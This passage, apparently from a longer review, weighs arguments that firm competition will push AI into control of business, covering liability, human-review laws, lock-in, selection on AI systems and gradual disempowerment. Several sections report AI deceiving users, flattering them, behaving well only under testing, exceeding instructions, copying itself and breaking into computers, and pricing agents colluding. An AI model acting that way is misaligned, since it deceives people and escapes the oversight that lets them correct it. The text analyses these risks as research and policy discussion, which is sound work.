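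Klarna hired people where its chatbot had disappointed customers, but it is still giving AI new tasks elsewhere. Its *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), a press release from November 17, announced an assistant that finds a product, buys it and handles other errands through WhatsApp or iMessage. The customer pays only when the goods arrive, which leaves some time to catch a mistaken purchase.

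These reversals show that a firm can lose by automating too early. They are weaker evidence about whether firms will keep people in charge, because the people Klarna hired answer customers' questions and don't run the company. They are also just a few well-known cases, and employers have attributed far more job cuts to AI this year. A firm that rehires because AI is not yet good enough may cut the same jobs again once AI improves.

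### Liability and insurance

When an AI agent makes a mistake, the firm that uses it usually has to pay. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims ruling does not bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to dispute, because an AI system owns nothing and somebody else has to pay the damages.

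The developer of the software could also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's software, which screens candidates for employers, discriminated against him. A federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 let the case proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling settled whether the software discriminated.

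Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, examine how to divide liability for harm between an AI's developer and its user. In their model, a user buys a prediction from the developer, decides how much thought to put into using it, and then makes a decision that may harm a third party. If users know how accurate the AI is, it is best to make them pay for all the harm, because they then think carefully and pay more for accurate AI, which gives the developer a reason to build it. But users who trust the AI too much think too little, and the developer can profit from their mistake by making the AI more or less accurate than it should be. Making the developer pay part of the damages can then help. People tend to trust AI that rarely fails, so holding only the firm that uses it liable probably gives that firm too little incentive to keep its staff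 alert.

European law on AI liability is incomplete. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on the subject in February 2025. The EU's revised rules on defective products cover software, and member states have until December 9, 2026 to adopt them. Under these rules, individuals can claim compensation for injury and damage, but businesses can't claim for lost profits.

A firm also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets uses an AI system that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, so a safeguard that removes the risk for $300,000 a year costs much less than the damage it prevents. But the firm can lose only its $50 million, so the safeguard saves it an average of $50,000 a year. If it cares only about profit, it won't buy the safeguard. Obidzinski and Oytana's model leaves this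 problem out by assuming both sides can always pay.

Insurance could fix this if the insurer covered the whole $1 billion and charged the firm much less for having the safeguard. But some insurers have been moving towards covering less AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Without cover, a wealthy firm has more reason to be careful because it bears the loss itself, but a poor firm's victims may get less compensation.

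A court also has to know whose AI did the damage before it can make anyone pay. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AI systems from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of the AIs connected the house to a defense contractor's network, and nobody can work out which one. They argue that even when the owner is known, liability will often deter too little, because capable agents may do harm without asking or telling anyone.

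### Legal duties to keep a person

Company law formally keeps people at the top of firms. Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons, as Arbel and colleagues note. Germany has the same rule for the management boards of its stock corporations. The UK requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, and France lets one company sit on another's board only through a permanent representative. AI systems are not legal persons in any of these places, so they cannot be directors.

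But directors may follow an AI system's advice every time, or let it run the business under them. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, argues that no corporation has eliminated managerial discretion because nobody can write rules for every event in advance. A manager ordered to buy materials at a fixed price, for example, couldn't save money if the market fell. An AI system might handle such surprises too, so this argument explains why firms need judgment but not why it has to be human judgment. Fagan expects that machines will eventually run some businesses without oversight, and that managers will become more like trustees who look after the property. A director with so little to do would still satisfy Delaware's rule.

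Other laws require human involvement in particular decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human review it. An insurer relying on the contract exception might therefore let software refuse claims and keep a few people to deal with complaints.

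A firm cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having a person sign off on automated decisions. European data protection authorities say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But even a reviewer with the power to overrule the software may not notice when they should.

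Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The systems the Act classifies as high-risk include those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or price life and health insurance. The requirement was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

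Articles 22 and 14 protect individuals from bad decisions about them. Neither requires a person to decide how much money an insurer sets aside for bad years or which markets it leaves, though these decisions matter most to the argument about control.

### Customers who prefer people

Even if AI makes better products, customers might pay more for human ones. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this with a small market for computer games. In their first study, 296 people each designed three games by improving plain ones, such as one resembling Tetris. For each game, they gave an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions, trying out the game between rounds. Other participants then stated how much they would pay, up to $1, to play the new version instead of the plain one for at least a minute. The designer received that amount as a bonus.

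An AI model also designed games by itself, sending a single message to the same coding agent with no chance to test or improve the result. AI wrote the code in both cases, so the experiment compared human direction with AI direction.

Participants offered an average of 47 cents for the games that AI designed alone and 37 cents for the games that people designed. Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 professionals (game developers, graphic designers and content creators) and had 549 new customers judge the games. The professionals did better than amateurs, but customers still offered 0.16 standard deviations less for their games than for the AI's, and rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. No group of outstanding human designers made games that beat the AI's best. Before they saw the AI's idea, both amateurs and professionals expected their own games to earn more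 than the AI's, by 9 cents and 17 cents respectively.

To test whether customers cared who had designed a game, only some of them were told. Across the studies, customers who weren't told offered 6.8 cents more for the AI's games, and those who were told offered 6.0 cents more. Those who were asked later correctly remembered who had designed 93% of the games, so they had paid attention. Knowing that their money would go to a human designer also made no difference.

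The 0.8-cent change is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents. Customers may therefore have moderately preferred human work without the experiment being large enough to detect it. Any such preference was too weak to outweigh the AI's better games.

A one-minute game made by a stranger is also a weak test of how much customers prefer human producers. Conlon and Schwardmann note that seeing the effort behind human-made products usually makes people value them more, and that customers might care more about a producer they know. They are unsure whether their results extend to markets with stars, such as music and books. Patients may also have reasons, which no game would reveal, for wanting a human doctor to explain a diagnosis.

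But such preferences mostly protect the jobs of people whom customers meet. Few drivers know who sets their insurer's reserves. An insurer could hire friendly people to answer the phones while software decided everything they were allowed to offer. The experiment is more troubling as evidence about who will decide what to make. That was one of the tasks people were expected to keep, and AI did it better than professionals, though only on a small scale.

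### Selling human judgment

A firm can also sell human judgment as a guarantee, as accounting firms already do. An auditor's signature is valuable partly because the auditor can lose a license or be sued if the accounts are false. As AI makes ordinary work cheap, customers may spend more on having an expert take responsibility for it.

Keeping an expert involved helps a firm only if the expert improves the result. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, simulated tasks of varying complexity for people, machines and the two together. In complex situations the combination could be the most valuable, but only when each made the other better. Otherwise the firm paid for both and could end up worse off than with either alone. The simulation does not show how often real firms combine the two successfully.

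PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* is more encouraging, although well-managed companies may simply be good at both using AI and overseeing it. The article mentions that finance chiefs are reluctant to hand executive decisions to AI. They may have good reasons, but they also have an interest in keeping their jobs. Senior managers usually decide what to automate, so this self-interest may protect human authority for a while, even where keeping people in charge makes the firm less profitable.

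Customers' biggest difficulty is knowing what they have paid for. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that consumers find it hard to judge how safe a product is, so unregulated markets often fail to reward safety. A client can't see whether an expert spent an hour or thirty seconds on a report, so a firm that spends thirty seconds can advertise expert review and undercut a careful rival that has to charge for the hour.

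### What competition does to these forces

Competition makes frequent, visible mistakes more expensive. A monopoly insurer that refuses valid claims keeps most of its customers because they have nowhere else to go, while an insurer with four rivals loses them. Customers who want to deal with a person also benefit from a choice of firms. If customers don't care whether a person does the work, as in the market for games, competition moves it to AI faster. Competition also leaves managers less room to protect their own positions, because the owners of a struggling firm look harder at what managers cost.

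Competition gives much less protection against rare disasters. Suppose a firm drops a safeguard and saves 5% of its costs, but now has a 2% chance each year of a failure that destroys it. It has an 82% chance of surviving for ten years, and until it fails it can charge less than a more careful rival, so the rival may go out of business first. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize a related problem, that a very powerful company might do enormous damage before the market punished it.

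Competition also weakens liability as a reason to keep people in charge. A firm with thin profits has less to lose, and it can put its riskiest AI system in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Fagan describes an extreme case, an automated tax-filing service with no traceable owner, which would leave customers with nobody to sue. The service could avoid paying tax, undercut services with known owners and gradually replace them.

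Legal duties withstand competition better because they also apply to a firm's rivals. An insurer that has to employ people to review complaints, for example, is at no disadvantage against a competitor with the same obligation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the steamboat, mining, meatpacking and garment industries, where American companies once competed by neglecting safety. They argue that such a race ends when regulation makes companies bear the cost of the harm they do.

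A firm that is legally required to keep people in charge may lose business to a competitor in a country without such a law, and governments take this into account. Britain relaxed its version of the GDPR's Article 22 in 2025, so that firms can automate most significant decisions if they offer human review on request. The European Commission's proposal to delay the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems was part of a package meant to make European companies more competitive.

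## How firm-level choices could become hard to reverse

Premise 6 is a claim about lock-in, which is when a change becomes too costly or impossible to reverse. A single firm can usually reverse its decision. If the insurer regrets handing its decisions to software, it can hire a new head of claims, just as Klarna hired people to talk to customers. Lock-in occurs only when many firms' decisions together change conditions for all of them, so that a firm that wants to go back can't afford to or can't find the people it needs.

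### Firms that grow and firms that shrink

Suppose that firms that let AI make most of their decisions have 10% of an industry's business and grow by 8% a year, while more cautious firms grow by 2%. Even if no manager ever changes policy, the delegating firms will have 26% of the business after 20 years and 52% after 40. If p is their share, it rises each year by

p(1 − p) × (1.08 − 1.02) / average growth factor

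The change in the first year is about half a percentage point. The formula is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. In practice the change could be much faster, because cautious firms can copy successful rivals instead of slowly losing business to them.

This process can reverse. If a new law made delegating firms pay for more of the damage they cause, and they then grew more slowly than the others, their share would fall. But the formula also contains the factor 1 − p, the cautious firms' share. Once that reaches zero, slower growth can no longer reduce the delegating firms' share, and somebody would have to found a new cautious firm. Reversing the process is therefore much easier if the rules change while some firms still have people in charge.

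### Whether selection favors selfish AI

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the same reasoning to AI systems, using the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three because developers build many different models, base new ones on the most successful old ones, and sell some far more widely than others.

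Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior, as in lions that kill other males' cubs. An AI system that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so the second may earn more and spread further. Systems that deceive people or make themselves hard to switch off would also last longer. Once AI systems design their own successors, many generations could pass in minutes, and the developers' original intentions would soon have little influence.

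Hendrycks calls an AI system's behavior "selfish" if it helps the system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. An AI system that takes over a clerk's job meets this definition, as did the industrial loom. AI that is selfish in this weak sense will almost certainly spread, but that doesn't imply that AI that deceives its owners and resists their control will spread too.

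Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and they have made many breeds meek and obedient. AI developers also decide which models to copy, and they have good reason to discard disobedient ones. Competition doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators and courts punish them. Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army might want aggressive AI.

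Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that developers have much real choice. They point out that OpenAI started as a nonprofit but gave investors a limited share of profits in 2019 because it needed money to keep up with richer rivals. Their better example is social media, where companies had full control over their recommendation algorithms but still kept the ones that held people's attention, including some that users might have been better off without.

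The experiments so far suggest that customers favor AI that pleases them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a flattering AI or a more balanced one. Those who got the flattering AI rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make up with the other person.

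This supports *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which argues that people select AI for being useful and submissive, even to the point of flattery, and that these traits are the opposite of selfishness. But flattery is a problem for a firm that relies on AI for advice, because a chief executive whose AI system praises every plan remains in charge but makes worse decisions.

El and Zou tested whether competition makes AI more deceptive in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained two small language models to win sales, votes or attention from an audience of simulated people, rewarding whichever messages the audience preferred. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the models produced more false or harmful content than before training, even though they were instructed to be truthful. With one of the training methods, one model's share of misleading sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, while its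 share of sales in competition with the untrained version was about 6 percentage points above an even split.

The increase in deception is worrying but mostly small in absolute terms, and it is not clear that the simulated customers rewarded it. Misleading pitches became about 50% more common for the other model, but its sales hardly changed. If deception had driven sales, that model should have sold more. El and Zou also asked real people to choose between 925 pairs of product descriptions, and they chose the trained model's description 56% of the time. This confirms that training made its pitches more persuasive, but doesn't show that deception was the reason.

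Developers can also select against such traits. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company's head of safety systems said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI gave up a finished product in a very competitive market, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that developers have only nominal influence.

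However, a developer can reject only what its tests reveal. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its outward behavior and will miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A company that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers give the model 100 million tasks a week, it will fail this way about 100 times a week. Hendrycks warns that a clever enough AI system could also behave well during tests in order to survive them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with that plan is already selfish, so selection can't be what made it selfish. They are right about where the selfishness came from, but selection by testing could still help it spread.

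Both sides agree that selection would become much more dangerous if AI systems copied themselves without human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this an "ecosystem" scenario, as opposed to a "breeder" scenario. Their reply to Boudry cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which the systems broke into computers to do so. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that the danger is further off than they suggest.

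Reversal is far easier while people control the copying of AI systems, because a developer can withdraw a bad model and lose only some revenue and a few months. If AI systems were copying themselves across the internet, people would have to find every copy, and the copies best at hiding would survive and multiply. Boudry notes that in centuries of trying, humanity has eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research on the *Evolvable AI* paper, human control over AI reproduction must be "absolute and complete". That would be difficult to achieve, because anyone can already copy an AI model whose developer has published it, and governments would have to restrict this.

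### When human firms disappear all at once

Gradual change gives people time to notice and respond, but *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows how competition between firms could remove human jobs suddenly. All three authors work at Google DeepMind, and they present their results as consequences of a model's assumptions, not as forecasts.

The model distinguishes competence (skill at the work itself) from coordination (how well workers cooperate as a firm grows). In the main example, making a product requires both coding and writing, and there are twelve specialists. Six are coders, who score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, and six are writers with the opposite scores. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two skills, so a low score in either skill pulls it down sharply. A coder working alone has a competence of 1.8, while a firm with equal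 numbers of coders and writers has a competence of 5. An AI system that scores 4 in both skills is therefore more competent than any of these people alone but less competent than an evenly split team.

If a firm has m workers, competence L and coordination c, each worker produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

The second factor is the benefit of dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The third is the net cost of coordination, which keeps rising as long as the coordination score c is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the number of workers is m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. The specialists have a coordination score of 0.75, so their best firm has six people, each producing 13.8 units. If AI coordination reached 1, output per worker would keep rising with firm size, and a single giant AI firm could supply a large enough market.

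Imas and colleagues compare two ways in which AI could improve. In both, a copy of the AI costs 1 to run and people won't work for less than 1. In the first, people and AI work in the same firm, and AI has a high coordination score of 0.96 from the start. As the AI's scores in both skills rise from 3 to about 3.3, the firm smoothly reduces its specialists from 4.58 (the model allows fractions of a job) to zero. In the second, AI scores 4 in both skills and improves only at coordination. People work in separate, all-human firms, which keep all twelve specialists until AI coordination reaches about 0.85. All twelve jobs then disappear at once, because an AI firm can make the product more cheaply than a human firm paying the lowest acceptable wage.

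The formula also shows that the margin is narrow. The last column gives the tax on running AI that would make human firms competitive again.

| AI coordination | Output per AI copy (13.8 per person in a human firm) | Specialists with jobs | Tax needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2 | 12 | None |
| 0.84 | 13.4 | 12 | None |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 18.3 | 0 | 33% |

Between 0.84 and 0.86, AI becomes only 5% more productive, but human employment falls from twelve to zero. Until then, nobody could see the drop coming from the number of jobs, though they might from falling pay. So today's fairly steady total employment is weak evidence that a sudden change isn't coming. Imas and colleagues think AI is still poor at coordination. They cite Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said in September 2026 that less than 10% of recent breakthroughs came from agents working together.

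"Sudden" here means after a small improvement in AI, not necessarily within a short time. All the human firms in the example have the same costs, so they all fail at the same point. Real firms have different costs, customers and contracts, and would fail at different times. The model also leaves out the months or years AI firms would need to build capacity and win customers. A whole economy would probably change less abruptly, though an industry of very similar firms, such as call centers, might come close to the example.

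In the model, a 2% tax on AI would bring back all twelve jobs if it came soon enough, because nothing is lost when a firm closes. In reality, the team would have split up, the customers would have signed other contracts, and a new firm would have to pay to start again. The tax would therefore have to be higher than the one in the table, and buyers would pay more for the product. Waiting would push both the tax and the price higher, because AI keeps improving while the former workers find other jobs or retire.

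### Machines that respond to machines

In Hendrycks and colleagues' story of the autonomous economy, every firm that lets AI make its decisions speeds up business for the others, until people can no longer follow it. Something similar has already happened in financial markets. On May 6, 2010, a fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster as trading volume rose, regardless of price. According to the staff of the two US agencies that regulate these markets, high-frequency trading firms bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling spread to the shares of individual companies, a few of which briefly traded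 for a cent.

The futures exchange's own software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover, and within about 15 minutes most shares were close to their earlier values. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Regulators soon required exchanges to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes. They later replaced this rule with one that blocks trades too far from the recent price. They also made brokers check orders automatically before sending them. If the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, all US share trading now normally stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020.

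Trading pauses gave people back some control over a process that had become too fast for them, with modest drawbacks. Investors can't sell during a pause, and pauses can cause other problems. On August 24, 2015, exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard to value funds that held the halted shares. But people did not take back the trading itself. Regulators set the limits in advance, and machines enforce them because a person could not react within seconds.

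The remedy also depended on features that most industries lack. When the exchange that lists a share halts trading, everyone else has to stop too, including brokers who trade outside the exchanges. The rules apply to every trader, so a cautious firm is at no disadvantage. A price that falls by half in a minute is obviously wrong, and an exchange can cancel the trades. If thousands of firms' AI systems were negotiating contracts and redirecting shipments in response to each other, no central body could pause them all, and nobody could recover goods that had already spoiled.

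Pricing programs can interact in a slower way that is harder to notice. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let two simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but their profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The programs had learned to punish price cuts, so when the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

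The pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to set high prices, too many for any shop to run, and the result depends on how the software learns. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that programs that also considered what they would have earned at other prices stayed much closer to competitive prices. But long training may no longer be necessary. In 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents based on the language model GPT-4 quickly settled on high prices, and that harmless-looking changes to the agents' instructions affected how high those prices were.

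The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, which began to use pricing software widely around 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in pricing, such as faster responses to rivals. Stations without a nearby competitor did not raise their profit margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it but rose by 28% if both did, according to the first version of the study in 2020. The increase began about a year after both had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs needed time to learn. The exact figure is uncertain because adoption was inferred, but better cost control would not easily explain why margins rose only when both rivals used the software.

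The two stations did not have to agree on prices for drivers to pay more. The owners could easily go back to setting prices by hand, but they have no reason to, because the software makes them money. Any reversal would have to come from governments. Competition law usually requires evidence of an agreement between firms, and programs that learn separately to keep prices high may leave no such evidence. Governments could instead limit how often prices change. Austria has restricted petrol price increases since 2011, at first to once a day at noon, while allowing cuts at any time. Such a rule costs little to enforce, but it slows stations' response when their own costs rise, and they may set a higher price at noon to be safe.

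### Fewer people who could take the work back

All these remedies require people who understand the work, including engineers who can test an AI system and staff who can run a human firm. Firms are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, which could be an early stage of the enfeeblement that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

Catalini and colleagues call the loss of the work that beginners trained on the "Missing Junior Loop". They also describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which the remaining experts write down what they know or correct AI's mistakes, and this produces data that trains AI to replace them. An expert may profit from doing this even though it makes it less likely that others will become experts later.

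Firms may not notice the loss for years. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that AI's output makes a firm look as capable as before, while fewer of its people could repair its systems in a crisis. Rohde offers no new data, but cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust firms' impressions of their own capabilities.

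Researchers have begun to measure the loss of skill directly. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* covered experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards, a large fall of about a fifth. The study compared periods of only three months, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed, so AI may not be responsible for the whole difference.

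Beginners may not acquire the skill at all. In a trial published by Anthropic in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of coding tools. Those who could use AI averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect among nearly a thousand high school students practicing mathematics in Turkey. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had practiced with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practiced without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm, so the loss depends on how people use AI.

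These studies measure individuals over days or months. None shows that a profession has lost the ability to do its work without AI, and enfeeblement of a whole society remains a conjecture. Many lost skills also don't matter. Few people need to know how to use a manual loom, for example.

If a profession did lose its experts, the main obstacle to recovery would be the time needed to train new ones. Suppose it has 1,000 experts, who each train for ten years and then work for 30, so about 33 retire each year and 33 trainees replace them. If firms stop hiring trainees today, the number of experts stays the same for ten years while people already in training finish, and then begins to fall. Even if firms notice at once and start hiring again, the first new experts will be ready ten years later, when only about 667 are left. AI could shorten this delay by giving trainees realistic practice, as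 Catalini and colleagues expect, and a profession that does most of its work with AI may need fewer experts anyway.

Preventing the shortage would be fairly cheap. The insurer that saves $15 million a year by automating its clerks' work could spend $1 million of that, or about 7%, on keeping 20 trainees at $50,000 each to settle some claims by hand and check others. But rivals could hire the trainees away once they were useful, so each insurer would prefer that others pay for the training. Britain has dealt with this problem since 2017 by charging large employers a levy of 0.5% of their payroll, which they can recover by spending it on approved training.

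## How the argument compares with gradual disempowerment

If every insurer in a country had handed its decisions to AI and none could afford to go back, voters could still demand that their government step in. But voters and governments might be losing influence too. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could replace people step by step in the economy, culture and the state, until people no longer control any of them. They call this gradual disempowerment, and it doesn't require any AI system to seize power or even want it.

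### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six claims.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. Two things keep them doing so. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions also depend on people's work and thought.
3. If institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
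4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect each other, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim. In a blog post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit writes that civilization suits people mainly because people are useful to it. Even if no law protects anybody, a government that ruins its population loses taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Similarly, an insurer that needs 400 clerks has to treat them well enough to keep them coming to work. Once software does the work, the insurer no longer needs the clerks' goodwill.

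History only partly supports the idea that being needed protects people. Slave owners depended on the work of the people they enslaved and treated them terribly, so being needed protects people only if they can refuse to work. People can also do well without being needed. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments pay them large pensions, partly because they vote and partly because younger people expect to retire too. But retired people are a minority, and other people's wages fund much of what they receive. Nobody knows whether votes would protect people as effectively if almost everyone lived on payments from the state.

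### Four reasons for firms to adopt AI

In the economic part of their argument, Kulveit and colleagues give four reasons why firms would replace people. One of them, competitive pressure, matches premises 2 to 5 of the corporate race argument almost exactly. They expect competition to push firms to adopt AI (premise 2) and to delegate authority to it (premise 4). They also expect AI to make faster and better decisions about investments and supply chains, so strict human oversight will hold a firm back (premise 3). Firms that insist on such oversight will be at a serious disadvantage and may be unable to compete (premise 5). Throughout society, they expect decision-makers who resist the pressure to delegate to lose their places to others who yield to it.

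Gradual disempowerment is a forecast, and the doubts about the corporate argument apply equally to it. A firm can stop requiring people to approve every AI action and still set limits in advance, and there is no good example yet of a firm that failed because it kept people in charge.

The other three reasons don't depend on rivals. Firms can copy software in minutes, whereas people need years of training. Firms can also adopt AI faster than governments can write rules for it, though the lack of rules permits adoption rather than motivating it. Finally, people who expect AI to take over a job stop training for that job. If students no longer train as claims handlers because they think the job will disappear, even an insurer with no rivals can't find claims handlers and buys more software. The prediction then comes true, although AI may not have been good enough to cause the change by itself.

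### How the checks weaken together

Kulveit calls it a shell game to answer the failure of one institution by pointing to another, because the other institution also needs people less than before. For example, if people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and share out the money. If the state stops responding to citizens, voters can replace the government, and if voters are badly informed, a healthy culture can correct them. Kulveit accepts that each of these replies is reasonable on its own.

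Suppose that markets, elections and public opinion each have a 20% chance of failing to protect people. The chance that all three fail together is 0.8% if the failures are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if they share a cause.

Tax is the clearest link between the economy and the state. In 2024 the US federal government raised about 84% of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and about 11% from corporate income tax. If AI companies' profits replaced wages as the main source of revenue, officials would have more reason to please a few companies and less reason to keep the population healthy and educated. Those companies could also spend some of their profits lobbying for rules that let them automate more.

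*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to oil states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil money has made many citizens comfortable. But those citizens have little say in how their countries are run, which makes the two countries better examples of disempowerment than they would be if most of their citizens were poor. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but has remained a democracy, perhaps because it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil.

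Culture is the hardest of the three to assess. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will produce more and more of what people read and watch, and will become a companion to many of them. In the past, a culture that made its members unproductive tended to die out, but this limit would disappear if AI did the work. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the source of the trouble, because people use the values they get from it to govern everything else. It cites social media algorithms as proof that such effects are already large, but the evidence is mixed. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones. After three months, those users had seen quite different material but were not measurably less polarized. An experiment on individuals could miss a slow change in a whole society, but this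 one does not support the idea that culture is the weakest point.

The claim that the three systems weaken each other also has a gap, because this feedback amplifies a change in either direction. Voters who still have money and influence could use them to protect the press and the courts, which would in turn protect the voters. To show that the systems would decline, one must identify a force that pushes them that way, and competition between firms is the most obvious candidate.

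### The two arguments side by side

| | Corporate AI race | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the change | Competition between firms | AI becoming a better substitute for people, with competition as one of several pressures |
| What it covers | Firms, jobs and the control of business | The economy, culture and the state |
| Whether AI must be misaligned or selfish | Not for people to become dependent on AI, but yes for the final disaster | No, according to Kulveit and colleagues, though critics disagree |
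| Speed | Faster as firms respond to each other, with sudden failures possible | Gradual, with no sudden jump in AI's abilities |
| Where it ends | An economy that runs without people, or destruction by selfish AI | Permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction |
| What would stop it | Rules that bind all rivals, human oversight of important decisions, public control of the most general AI | Protecting human influence in all three areas at once, for which nobody has a complete plan |

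The corporate argument can reasonably be treated as the economic part of gradual disempowerment. The two share four premises, so measuring how much oversight slows a firm down provides evidence about both. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies them this way, placing AI's displacement of workers under "gradual loss of control". Kulveit and colleagues' broader argument also covers courts and regulators, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out of their story about the autonomous economy, and explains why these institutions might give way. Britain's decision to let firms automate more decisions about people, and the European Commission's proposal to delay its rules on high-risk AI, are small examples of economic pressure loosening a legal check.

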